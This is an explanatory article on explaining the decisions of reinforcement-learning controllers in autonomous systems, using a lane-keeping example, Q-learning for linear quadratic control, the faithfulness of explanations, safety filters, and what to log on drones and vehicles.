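# Explaining the decisions of controllers learned by reinforcement learning in autonomous systems

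## What a learned controller is, and what it means to explain one

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. A cruise control measures the speed and sets the throttle. A drone's flight controller measures tilt and rotation and sets the speed of each motor. Traditionally, an engineer derives the rule from equations that describe the machine. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the rule by trial and error. It tries commands, often in a simulator, records what each one led to and how the result scored, and adjusts the rule until the total score stops improving. The resulting rule is often a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numbers are set by this process rather than by an engineer. The network may steer very well, but an engineer can't tell from reading its numbers why it made a drone bank left at a particular moment.

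People use learned controllers despite the difficulty of explaining them because they perform well. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), a paper on drone racing, a neural controller outperformed human world-champion pilots at a 2025 autonomous drone championship. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) says it is largely accepted that controllers built from data beat classical ones on flying robots, but warns that the comparisons can mislead because engineers often tune the classical controller by hand and stop once it is good enough. Where a carefully tuned classical controller would do the job, using it avoids much of the difficulty of explaining a learned one.

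Research on explaining learned controllers draws on control engineering and on explainable AI (XAI), which studies how to make the outputs of machine-learned models understandable to people. The terminology of this research is not settled. Saulières (2025) reviewed over 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no consensus on how to classify them. A very small example is enough to define the terms that matter.

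### A vehicle in its lane

Take a vehicle that should follow the centre line of its lane. Let x be its lateral offset in metres. At each time step the controller reads x and commands a sideways correction u, and the next offset is x + u. In control terms, x is the state, u is the action, and the rule x_next = x + u is the dynamics. The controller, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, is the function that maps x to u. The general linear form of the dynamics is x_next = ax + bu. Here a = 1, so an uncorrected offset stays the same, and b = 1, so a command of one metre moves the vehicle one metre.

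The designer also has to define good driving. In this example, the cost of each step is x² + 2u², so being off-centre and steering both add to it. The weights are s = 1 on the offset and r = 2 on the effort. The best controller has the lowest total cost over all future steps. In reinforcement learning papers, the goal is usually to maximise reward, which is cost with a minus sign.

The controller and vehicle form a closed loop because each correction changes the offset that the controller reads next. When the vehicle is 1 m off-centre, the cost of the current step is 1 + 2u², which is lowest at u = 0 (no steering), so the only reason to steer is to reduce the cost of later steps.

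To find the best controller, suppose that the total future cost from offset x is Px² for some number P. (With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, it does take this form.) Taking action u now and acting as well as possible afterwards then costs

x² + 2u² + P(x + u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 4u + 2P(x + u) = 0, so u = -Kx with gain K = P/(2 + P). If this is the best action, the expression above must itself equal Px². Substituting u and dividing by x² leaves

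P = 1 + 2P/(2 + P), or P² - P - 2 = 0.

The roots are 2 and -1. P cannot be negative because the total cost is a sum of squares, so P = 2 and K = 0.5. The best controller is therefore u = -0.5x. It reduces an offset of 1 m to 0.5 m, 0.25 m, 0.125 m and so on. The steps cost 1.5, 0.375, 0.094 and so on, for a total of 2, which equals P.

This is the smallest case of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem of control theory. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) gives the same result in matrix form for states and actions with several components. In the notation used here, K = (R + B'PB)⁻¹B'PA, where a prime denotes a transpose and P solves the Riccati equation, a matrix version of the quadratic above.

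A controller's behavior depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the drive ends after a fixed number of steps, with a penalty of x² on the final offset x. The best gain is 1/3 with one correction left, 5/11 (about 0.45) with two, and 21/43 (about 0.49) with three. Two controllers with the same weights could therefore steer differently at the same offset only because one counts fewer future steps.

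### Learning the controller from records

The calculation used a and b. Recht describes reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics. The learner has only records, each containing an offset, the correction tried there, the cost and the next offset. Ordinary machine learning also fits functions to records, but its task is to predict a quantity from given inputs. In reinforcement learning, the learner can vary u and so influence which data it gets.

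Many methods work through the Q-function, the estimated total future cost of taking action u in state x and following the controller from then on. For the vehicle under its best controller it is

Q(x, u) = x² + 2u² + 2(x + u)².

At x = 1, Q is 3 for no correction, 2 for a correction of half a metre, and 3 for a correction of the full metre. Given Q, the controller can act without using the dynamics, by picking the u with the lowest Q.

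Q-learning finds such a function using Bellman's equation, which requires Q(x, u) to equal the cost of the present step plus the lowest Q available in the next state. At x = 1 and u = -0.5, the step costs 1.5, the next offset is 0.5, and the lowest Q there is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The sum is 2, which is the value of Q(1, -0.5). The learner starts from a guess and, after every recorded step, moves Q(x, u) slightly towards the observed cost plus the lowest current Q at the observed next state. It doesn't need a and b, because the next state comes from the record. Most implementations also multiply future cost by a discount factor slightly below 1, which the vehicle example leaves out. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table or formula for Q with a neural network. Other methods adjust the controller directly, without a Q-function, or train a controller and a Q-function together.

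Q-learning is one way to go straight from data to a controller. An engineer with records could instead estimate a and b from them and then solve the Riccati equation as if the estimates were exact. In the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) call a design that skips the estimation step direct data-driven control, though many authors drop the word "direct". They describe model-free reinforcement learning, which builds no model of the dynamics, as needing extremely large amounts of data and having no built-in guarantee of safety. On linear quadratic problems, Recht found model-free reinforcement learning considerably less effective than simple schemes that fit a model first.

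Without a known model, we also lose the derivation that explains the gain. An engineer who knows the model can calculate the gain of 0.5 from a, b, s and r, and anyone can check the calculation. When Q-learning arrives at 0.5, the dynamics have affected the Q-values, but nobody has written the dynamics down. A controller can still be hard to understand when the model is known. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) point out in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* that engineers and operators also struggle with controllers based on rigorous theory when the mathematics is complex enough.

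### Why explaining a single prediction is not enough

The best-known XAI tools relate one output of a model to its inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input, and SHAP divides an output among the inputs by a rule from cooperative game theory. Applied to the vehicle, such a tool would show that the offset is the only input and that each metre of it contributes -0.5 to the command. This correctly and completely describes the controller as a function from input to output, but it leaves out most of what one would want to know.

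A second vehicle responds more strongly to steering, x_next = x + 1.5u, and its designer weighted offset and effort equally, s = r = 1. The same algebra gives P = 4/3 and again u = -0.5x. The two controllers agree on every input, so a method that uses only inputs and outputs must give the same explanation for both. The gain alone does not show that an offset of 1 m falls to 0.5 m in the first vehicle but to 0.25 m in the second, or that the first designer cared twice as much about effort, relative to offset, as the second did.

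Feedback also makes experiments on a running controller easy to misread. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026), on controllers that act on fast air flows, points out that the controller changes the flow it then senses, so experimenters have to account for feedback when they design their interventions. Suppose an engineer adds a false 0.2 m to the vehicle's offset reading to find out how much that reading matters. The controller steers to correct the false offset until the vehicle is 0.2 m on the other side of the centre line. The altered reading is then zero, and the controller commands no steering. An engineer who checked only the commands at that point would conclude that the false reading has no effect.

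A feedback loop also changes the effect of small errors. Suppose the controller is explained using the imitation u = -0.5x + 0.02, whose commands are off by 2 cm everywhere. In closed loop, the imitation settles the vehicle 4 cm from the centre line, while the original brings the offset to zero. Yin and colleagues therefore ask for what they call behavioral fidelity, meaning that a stand-in should match the controller's outputs and also produce the same motion when it runs the system.

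An explanation can also cover the consequences an action is meant to bring about. Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, trained a controller for the traffic lights of one simulated intersection and blocked a lane upstream of the sensors for 600 simulated seconds. A queue grew where no sensor could detect it, so the controller's inputs looked normal. SHAP identified the inputs behind each choice of signal but did not show what the choice would lead to, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to override the lights. Gozlan and Goldman built the scenario to expose this weakness, and SHAP is only meant to show what mattered in the present input.

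### A simplified model and a rule for reading it

Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, note that the field has no agreed definition of an explanation and propose one with two parts. The first is a simplified model from a class that people can understand, which need not capture the full complexity of the original. The second is a fixed rule, which they call the interpretability function, for turning that model's parameters into the quantities to report. LIME and SHAP both fit this definition. In LIME, the model is a linear regression and the rule is to report its coefficients unchanged. SHAP uses linear models for every possible ordering of the inputs, and its rule averages each input's contribution over the orderings.

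The separation is useful because one simplified model supports several readings. Suppose the vehicle's controller is a neural network whose outputs lie very close to -0.5x, and an engineer fits a straight line to them. Reporting the slope gives "half a metre of correction per metre of offset". Combining the slope with the dynamics gives "the offset halves at every step". Inverse optimal control, the reading that Porcari and colleagues favour, works back to a cost function and gives "steering effort weighs twice as much as offset". A manager and a control engineer might well want different readings. The separation also shows that an explanation can go wrong in two places. The line may fit the network badly, or the reading may rely on an error from outside the line, such as a wrong value for b.

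This definition does not clearly cover free text, such as a written reason that a language model produces alongside an action, because such text contains no obvious simplified model to inspect. It also does not require the simplified model to be good, so faithfulness needs separate treatment.

Explanations also differ in how much of the controller they cover. A local explanation covers one decision or a small region of states, and a global explanation covers the whole controller. Porcari and colleagues count an explanation of a single trajectory as local, whereas Saulières treats a sequence of actions as a separate target, between a single action and the whole policy. Yin and colleagues use four levels: a single state, its neighbourhood, a larger region, and the entire state space.

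It is easy to apply a local explanation too widely. If the steering hardware limits every correction to 0.3 m, and we treat that limit as part of the controller, the command is still -0.5x up to an offset of 0.6 m. At 1 m the command is -0.3, and it stays there if the offset changes a little, so a local method that measures sensitivity would report that the offset has no influence on the steering. That is true near 1 m but wrong as a description of the whole controller. The problem also arises outside toy examples. When Porcari and colleagues explained one controller of an inverted pendulum, they obtained different cost weights near the upright position than near the horizontal one.

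### Faithful or merely plausible

When the original vehicle, without the limit, is 1 m off-centre, the controller commands -0.5. A passenger might be told that the controller did all it could, because the steering cannot move the vehicle by more than half a metre per step. This explanation is false, since the same controller commands -1 at an offset of 2 m, but it sounds plausible and fits what the passenger saw.

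The distinction comes from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. For controllers, a more practical definition is that an explanation is faithful if its claims about the controller hold when someone tests the controller. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a similar standard for language models, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The half-metre explanation fails this standard because anyone who believed it would predict -0.5 at an offset of 2 m.

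Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people's opinions cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to assess this would not need the explanation. If users make better decisions with an explanation, that is also little evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

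Some researchers distinguish explainable controllers, which people analyse after training, from interpretable ones, which are transparent by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably and regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs checking. The check is trivial for the controller u = -0.5x, but not for a decision tree with hundreds of branches.

Few explanations will pass every test, because a simplified model loses information by design and a determined critic can nearly always find an input where it departs from the original. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a yes-or-no verdict is unproductive and that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. One such measure is fidelity, which is how closely an explanation or stand-in agrees with the controller on stated test cases. With the steering limit in place, the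 rule u = -0.5x has perfect fidelity for offsets up to 0.6 m but is off by 0.2 m at an offset of 1 m. Someone who knows both facts can use the rule safely, but an average over all offsets would hide them.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models which always give the same outputs also reason in the same way. The two vehicles are a counterexample. Q-learning on each would produce a different Q-function but the same control law, u = -0.5x, so comparing their commands could not reveal which trade-off or expected motion led to them. Testing a claim about either requires examining the Q-function and the dynamics as well.

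*Explaining data-driven control in autonomous systems* (Zou, Perrusquia Guzman and Guo, 2024) argues that explanations built on input-output relations lack depth for data-driven control. It aims to show what a Q-learning controller has learned from its data, and pairs the controller with a fitted model of the state transitions to answer what-if questions as well. A companion paper, *Explainable data-driven Q-learning control* (Perrusquía, Zou and Guo, 2024), motivates this work by safety, because a controller that has inferred the transitions wrongly has not learned its task properly and may endanger itself and its surroundings.

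## Choosing the question and keeping the records to answer it

People may ask what a controller has learned about its system. After an incident, though, an operator is more likely to ask which sensor reading made the vehicle swerve, and a safety assessor may care most about how the vehicle will behave on roads where nobody has tested it. These questions call for different methods and different records. Some of the records cannot be reconstructed afterwards, so it is best to choose the questions before the vehicle runs.

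### Behavior, outcomes and predictions

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things one might explain. Behavior is the action the controller chooses in a given situation. Outcomes are the measurable consequences, such as the next state or the total reward. Predictions are estimates of outcomes, made by the controller or by an outside observer.

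Beechey and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right, but turning left would lead to the destination by an equally long route. The sign explains why the vehicle turned right, but it does not affect the distance travelled. The vehicle ignores the distances on the signs, but an observer can use them to predict the length of the trip. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work using Shapley values often left unclear whether it was explaining behaviour, outcomes or predictions, and that none of it explained outcomes.

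The lane-keeping vehicle gives a numerical example of the same separation. At x = 1, its behavior is the correction u = -0.5, and its Q-function predicts a total future cost of 2. Suppose a wet road halves the effect of steering, so that x_next = x + 0.5u, and nobody retrains the controller. The behavior and the prediction stay the same, but the offset now falls by only a quarter at each step, and the total cost is 1.5/(1 - 0.75²), or about 3.4. Someone who reported 2 as the outcome would be wrong, even though they had read the Q-function correctly.

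### Questions, access and methods

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by the part of reinforcement learning they explain: the agent model, the reward, the state or the task. This helps readers find literature, but engineers working on a particular vehicle also need to know which methods they can use with the access they have. The table starts from the question instead. Saulières describes many of the methods in it.

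| Question | What it concerns | Access needed | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has the controller learned about the system? | The basis of its predictions | The Q-function and cost weights, plus logs to fit a model for comparison | Reading the Q-function matrix; dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc), a least-squares fit of the dynamics |
| What is it in effect optimising? | Behavior across many states | Logs only, if they are rich enough to fit the dynamics | Inverse optimal control |
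| Which inputs drove this action? | Behavior | The ability to query the controller, plus logs of typical inputs | LIME; SHAP; saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that affect the action most |
| Why not another action? | Behavior, outcomes or predictions | The ability to query the controller, a simulator or fitted model, or the Q-function | Counterfactual states; what-if simulation; comparison of Q-values |
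| What does it expect to happen? | Predictions | The Q-function for the total; usually the training run for the details | Reward decomposition, which splits the expected total by type of reward |
| Would it act the same elsewhere? | Behavior | The ability to query the controller, plus a simulator or varied logs; policy graphs also need a value estimate | VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the controller; abstract policy graphs, which group similar states and show the transitions between groups |

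The question "Why not another action?" is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks why the vehicle, 1 m off-centre, commanded -0.5 and not -1. One answer is that it would have commanded -1 at an offset of 2 m, which an engineer can find just by querying the controller. Another is that the Q-function assigns a cost of 3 to -1 and 2 to -0.5. An engineer could also simulate both actions and report the outcomes. On the wet road, the simulated costs would be about 3.9 for -1 and 3.4 for -0.5, so -1 is still worse, but by less than half the margin in the Q-function.

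The Q-function is often missing. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, trained a neural controller for a 1.2 kg drone with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts the controller directly. The network on the drone takes in 15 numbers and outputs four motor commands. PPO training normally also produces an estimate of future reward for each state, but not for each action, and this estimate isn't needed for flight. To compare two actions, an engineer would have to save the estimate and combine it with a model that predicts the next state.

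A simulator can be accurate enough to explain a drone's flight path but still give a misleading picture of individual motor commands. Hegre and colleagues found that the drone's position and velocity were largely consistent between simulation and a real flight, while its motor commands differed more. They suspect the cause was inaccurate estimates of how quickly the motors respond.

Many of the questions people ask are simpler than those in the table. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work, and collected 1,893 questions they would ask the robots. The largest category, at 21.4%, concerned details of execution, such as the temperature at which the robot cooked the food. These can be answered from a good log without analysing the controller. Why-questions made up 9.8%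 and had the second-lowest average importance of the 12 categories. Participants rated questions about how the robot would handle difficulties and make sure it acted correctly as the most important, although these made up only 6.1%. Only four participants had programmed a robot, so a list from engineers would probably look different. Still, the ratings are a reason to put more work into answering "would it act the same elsewhere?" than the research focus on why-questions suggests.

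Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a language model answering questions on a robot's behalf may make up its answers if it has no record of what the robot did. Those answers could be plausible, and nobody could check them.

### What to log at each step

A usable log records, for each control step, the state estimate the controller received, how its inputs were scaled, the software and network versions, any exploration noise, and the action before and after every filter and limit.

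The state estimate matters because the controller never has access to the true state. If the vehicle is 1 m off-centre but its camera software estimates 0.6 m, the command is -0.3. An investigator who has only an accurate position from a roadside camera will see the controller suddenly steer too weakly.

Delayed data cause similar trouble. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes learned cruise controllers for a test in which 100 vehicles smoothed stop-and-go traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. One input was a target speed based on traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes. To explain what one of these cars did, an investigator needs the target it received at that moment, not a later and better reconstruction of the traffic.

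Input scaling is easy to overlook. Jang and colleagues rescaled every input to lie between -1 and 1 in one of their designs. If the lane vehicle's software divides the offset by 5, the network receives 0.2 for an offset of 1 m, and its slope is -2.5 per scaled unit. The controller is still u = -0.5x, but nobody can convert the slope back to a value per metre without knowing the factor of 5.

Outputs need the same care. The *Neural Networks* page of PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, documents the module that came out of the work of Hegre and colleagues. The module converts the inputs from one coordinate convention to another and turns the network's motor forces into the normalised commands that PX4 expects. If the drone is too aggressive or unresponsive, the user can tune a thrust coefficient. The same network then flies the drone differently, and the reason can't be found in the network's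 parameters.

A software version number may not identify the controller. According to PX4's *RAPTOR* page, this small neural controller loads its parameters from a memory card, and users can replace them without reinstalling the firmware. A checksum of the parameter file would identify the network, but neither of RAPTOR's two log messages has a field for one. RAPTOR also carries an internal state from step to step, so the same inputs can produce different commands. To reproduce a command, an engineer needs that state or an unbroken log from which to rebuild it.

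Exploration noise is a random amount that software adds to commands during learning, to find out what other actions lead to. If the lane vehicle commands -0.7 at an offset of 1 m and -0.2 of that was noise, the state can explain only the remaining -0.5. The noise also helps anyone who later fits a model. Without it, u is always exactly -0.5x and the offset halves at each step, so a = 1.25 and b = 1.5 fit the records as well as the true values, a = 1 and b = 1.

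### When a limiter changes the action

Suppose the lane vehicle has just changed lanes and is 4 m from the centre of the new lane. The controller outputs a correction of -2 m. A limiter in the steering software caps every correction at 1 m, so it reduces this one to -1 m, and the vehicle ends the step at 3 m instead of 2 m.

The vehicle moved 1 m because the limiter restricted the network's correction of -2. The offset of 4 m determined the direction of the movement, but any offset of 2 m or more on that side would have moved the vehicle just as far. An explanation of the network alone would be that the offset produced the correction at -0.5 per metre, which is true of the network but misstates why the vehicle moved as it did. A Q-function learned without the limiter also underestimates the future cost, putting it at 2 × 4² = 32, whereas the limited vehicle passes through 3 m, 2 m and 1 m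 and accumulates a cost of 37.

Logging only one of the two actions leads to further mistakes. If the log holds only the requested action, -2, an engineer who knows that a = 1 will calculate b = 0.5 from this step and conclude that steering is half as effective as it is. If the log holds only the executed action, -1, the controller appears to have a gain of 0.25. An engineer who inferred a cost function from that gain would conclude that steering effort weighs 12 times as much as offset, when the true ratio is 2. Engineers need the executed action to fit the dynamics and the requested action to describe the controller.

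*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) groups safety filters by how they change the action. Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as the limiter does. Replacement substitutes a different action, which may come from a backup controller or be chosen at random from the safe ones, so it may not resemble the requested action. Masking restricts the controller to safe actions before it chooses, so there may be no rejected request to record, and the log should hold the set of permitted actions instead.

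These filters are also designed never to accept an unsafe action, even if that means rejecting a safe one. "The filter could not verify that the action was safe" therefore explains an override more accurately than "the action was dangerous".

In the acceleration-based design of Jang and colleagues, a filter can override the acceleration that the network proposes. If a modified time to collision falls to 6 seconds or less, a failsafe brakes at 3 m/s². If the gap to the car ahead is too large, another rule accelerates at 1.5 m/s². The failsafe is designed to overestimate the car's own speed. When both cars drive at 30 m/s, it therefore brakes at any gap of 30 m or less even though the gap isn't closing, and no analysis of the network could explain that braking.

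The filter also affected what the network learned, because Jang and colleagues gave the network both gap thresholds as inputs and penalised overrides during training. A car may keep well clear of a threshold because of that penalty. For the road test they deployed a different design, which worked through the cars' adaptive cruise control, so there too the network did not set the acceleration directly.

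If a filter runs during training, the meaning of the Q-function depends on which action the training software stores. Krasowski and colleagues list four options: the requested action, the requested action with a penalty for triggering the filter, the executed action, or both of the last two. In the example, storing the requested action leads to equal Q-values for -2 and -1 at 4 m, since the vehicle moves identically. Adding a penalty lowers the value of -2, and a reader could mistake the penalty for a fact about the road. If the software stores only executed actions, there is no data on -2 at 4 m, so its value there is extrapolated.

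### Records from real drones and roads

PX4's public documentation of what it records is unusually detailed. *RaptorInput (UORB message)* defines a log entry, intended for debugging and later analysis, that contains the exact inputs to the RAPTOR network, including the network's previous action and the time of the sensor sample. *RaptorStatus (UORB message)* adds whether the network was in control, whether any input was out of date, and why the network did not run at a given step.

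The status entries can matter more than the inputs. If no new target position arrives within 200 milliseconds, RAPTOR uses the drone's current position as its target. A drone that stops halfway along its path may have stopped only because of this timeout. The flag for an outdated target would show this, but an analysis of which inputs influenced the motors would miss it. To capture all of this, PX4 recommends logging eight message types at the maximum rate, including the targets, state estimates and motor commands.

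PX4's *NeuralControl (UORB message)* defines a record for the module based on the work of Hegre and colleagues. It contains the network's 15 inputs, its four raw outputs and the computing time. A separate message holds the commands that reach the motors, so a log with both shows the action before and after rescaling. PX4's *Neural Network Module* page explains that the autopilot saves the network's record only if the user has switched on the debug logging profile, so an operator who left it off will find the record missing after an incident. Storage is a weak reason to leave it off, because each record takes 92 bytes, or about 60 kilobytes a second at the 650 updates per second of the drone's flight board.

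Good logs also let engineers try out other controllers afterwards. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses log files and detailed speed measurements from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 to examine learned controllers that set speed limits on Interstate 24. The researchers ran an older rule-based algorithm alongside, without letting it affect traffic. They also gave the controller finer speed measurements in place of its usual coarse data. Such experiments show which limits another algorithm or a better sensor would have produced, but not how traffic would have responded to them, because drivers saw only the limits on the signs.

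## Reading what a Q-learning controller has learned

When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the whole Q-function fits into one small matrix, M. The lane vehicle's Q-function, x² + 2u² + 2(x + u)², expands to 3x² + 4xu + 4u², so its matrix is

M = [3, 2; 2, 4],

where the semicolon starts a new row. M_xx = 3 multiplies x² and M_uu = 4 multiplies u². M_xu and M_ux are both 2 and share the coefficient of xu. An engineer can read the controller's gain and its expected future cost from M, and also something about the dynamics, though less than one might hope.

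### Learning the matrix from records

Bradtke, Ydstie and Barto (1994), in *Adaptive linear quadratic control using policy iteration*, proved that a form of Q-learning converges to the best controller for such problems. Earlier convergence proofs covered only systems with a finite number of states. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a starting gain K that brings the state back to zero. Run the system with u = -Kx plus exploration noise, and record each state, action, cost and next state.
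2. Find the M that best satisfies Bellman's equation for this gain, Q(x, u) = cost + Q(x_next, -Kx_next). The entries of M enter this equation linearly, so ordinary least squares is enough.
3. Replace the gain with K = M_uu⁻¹M_ux, which picks the action with the lowest Q in every state.
4. Repeat from step 2, with new or old records, until the gain stops changing.

Suppose the lane vehicle starts with K = 1, which cancels the whole offset in one step. Three records then determine M:

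| Offset | Action | Cost | Next offset | Bellman's equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | 3 | 0 | M_xx - 2M_xu + M_uu = 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | M_xx = 1 + (M_xx - 2M_xu + M_uu) |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | M_uu = 2 + (M_xx - 2M_xu + M_uu) |

The bracket is the cost of continuing from an offset of 1 m with the current gain, which is 3 in the top row. So M_xx = 4, M_uu = 5 and M_xu = 3, and the improved gain is 3/5. Repeating the calculation on the same records changes the gain to 0.506 and then to 0.50002.

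Alsalti, Lopez and Müller (2024), in *An efficient data-based off-policy Q-learning algorithm for optimal output feedback control*, reuse one set of records in this way. They prove that the gain from every round stabilises the system and that the gains converge quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each round once the gain is close to optimal.

The records must include exploration noise. If the vehicle had always commanded exactly u = -x, every record would repeat the equation in the top row. The matrix [2, 0; 0, 1] also satisfies that equation, but its gain is zero, so the improved controller computed from it would never steer. The actions must vary enough, for long enough, to determine every entry of M, a requirement control engineers call persistent excitation.

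The starting gain also matters. With K = 0 the vehicle stays 1 m off-centre forever, its total cost is infinite, and the middle row of the table becomes M_xx = 1 + M_xx, which has no solution. Any gain between 0 and 2 works for the lane vehicle, but for an unfamiliar machine someone has to find a suitable gain. Li and Dong (2024), in *Data-Based Efficient Off-Policy Stabilizing Optimal Control Algorithms for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, point out that this normally requires a model of the system, which Q-learning is meant to do without. They begin with an artificial stable system and gradually change it into the real one. Alsalti and colleagues instead calculate a starting gain from the recorded data.

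*Model-Free Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Linear Quadratic Problems with Regime Switching* (2026) extends this approach to systems that switch at random between regimes, as a vehicle might between dry and wet roads. It still has to start from a set of stabilising gains, one per regime. It learns a separate Q-function for each regime, so there are several to read.

The remaining condition is that the system is controllable, meaning the actions can steer every part of the state. Bradtke, in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*, tested the procedure on a simulated flexible beam with 20 state variables and one control input. For this system M has 231 separate entries, and Bradtke collected 500 time steps of data for each gain. After eight improvements, the gain was as close to the best one as the computer's precision allowed. The exploration noise was plain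 random noise, which worked very well although it did not meet the theorem's formal condition.

The usual form of Q-learning learns the best Q-function directly, using the lowest Q available in the next state, but Bradtke found that this can produce a very bad controller. In the lane example, the matrix for the discarded root P = -1 is [0, -1; -1, 1], which satisfies Bellman's equation exactly. Its controller is u = x, which doubles the offset at every step. In Bradtke's experiments on a similar one-state system, the direct method converged to whichever solution, good or bad, was near its initial guess. An engineer who inspects the matrix would notice the problem because M_xx is 0, whereas a correct value includes the weight on the offset and must be at least 1.

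### Gain and future cost

The general form of M follows from the definition of the Q-function. If the controller's total future cost from state x is x'Px, then taking action u first costs

Q(x, u) = x'Sx + u'Ru + (Ax + Bu)'P(Ax + Bu).

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

M = [S + A'PA, A'PB; B'PA, R + B'PB].

To find the best action, set the derivative with respect to u to zero: 2M_ux x + 2M_uu u = 0, so u = -M_uu⁻¹M_ux x. Putting this action back into Q gives the lowest cost from x, and for the best controller that cost is x'Px. Therefore

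P = M_xx - M_xu M_uu⁻¹ M_ux.

For the lane vehicle, the gain is 2/4 = 0.5 and P is 3 - 2 × 2/4 = 2. These match the values from the Riccati equation, but this calculation does not use a or b.

M also shows how much a different command would add to the total cost. Completing the square turns the vehicle's Q-function into 2x² + 4(u + 0.5x)², so a command that differs from the controller's choice by d metres adds 4d². The factor of 4 is M_uu = R + B'PB, which is 2 + 2 here, so half of the extra cost comes from the weight on steering effort and half from the offsets that follow.

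The formula for P holds only once training has converged. After the first round in the example, M was [4, 3; 3, 5], and the formula gives 2.2. That is the cost of acting as well as possible once and then returning to the old gain of 1. The controller that M describes uses gain 1 throughout, and its total cost from 1 m is 3. For any gain K, the cost of the controller that M describes is M_xx - M_xu K - K'M_ux + K'M_uu K, which is 4 - 3 - 3 + 5 = 3 here. Comparing this result with the formula for P is a quick way to check whether training stopped too early.

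### Dynamics in the matrix

The dynamics shaped M, so it is natural to try to get them back out. Subtracting the known cost weights leaves

[A B]'P[A B].

For the lane vehicle this is [2, 2; 2, 2], and since P = 2, the dynamics must satisfy a² = 1, b² = 1 and ab = 1. The solutions for (a, b) are (1, 1), which is the true vehicle, and (-1, -1). If nobody steers, the true vehicle stays at an offset of 1 m, whereas the alternative jumps to 1 m on the other side. The cost function has the same value at both offsets, and u = -0.5x is the best controller for both vehicles.

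The sign is all that remains open here, and the rest can be useful. Suppose the controller had learned on the wet road, where steering is half as effective. M would then be about [4.37, 1.69; 1.69, 2.84], with a gain of 0.59. An engineer who saw only the gain might suppose that the designer had put less weight on effort. Subtracting the weights leaves [3.37, 1.69; 1.69, 0.84], from which b/a = 0.5, so the controller learned from a vehicle that responded weakly to steering. (If training used a discount factor, the engineer has to divide by it as well. Forgetting a factor of 0.9 would make a come out as 0.95 instead of 1, as if the offset shrank by itself.)

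With several states, much more than a sign remains open. Because P is positive definite, there is an invertible matrix L with P = L'L, and the remainder becomes

(L[A B])'(L[A B]).

The entries of this product are the inner products of the columns of L[A B]. They fix the length of each column and the angles between columns, but not the direction in which the whole set points. Let U be any rotation or reflection, so that U'U = I. Multiplying all the columns by U leaves the product unchanged. Conversely, two sets of columns with the same lengths and angles always differ by such a U. The dynamics that fit M are therefore exactly

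[A₂ B₂] = L⁻¹UL[A B], for every rotation or reflection U.

Q-learning would arrive at the same Q-function matrix M on any of these alternative systems, so neither more data nor more precise arithmetic would distinguish them. The cost of a controller with gain K satisfies P = S + K'RK + (A - BK)'P(A - BK). The last term depends on the dynamics only through [A B]'P[A B], which is the same for all the alternatives, so the same P solves the equation for each. With positive weights, the controller also stabilises each one.

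Suppose a drone should hover over a point, and its east and north offsets each follow the lane vehicle's rule and carry the same cost weights. Here P is 2 times the identity matrix, and U can be a quarter turn. If the drone is 1 m too far east and corrects by half a metre, it ends up 0.5 m east of the point. Under the alternative dynamics, the same correction leaves it 0.5 m north of the point. M is the same in both cases. It determines how costly the next state will be, which for this drone means how far it will be from the point, but an operator cannot tell from M whether the drone will hit a mast to the north.

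The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of states n, because rotations have n(n - 1)/2 degrees of freedom. There is 1 for the drone's two offsets and 190 for Bradtke's beam, out of the 420 numbers in the beam's A and B.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met the same obstacle in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, where they tried to learn a model of a partly observed linear system by predicting only costs. One of their methods estimates a matrix of this kind and factorises it, but rotating the internal state does not change the costs, so two factorisations may have different coordinates. They added a regression to align the predicted next states with the estimated ones, which meant using data about states as well as costs.

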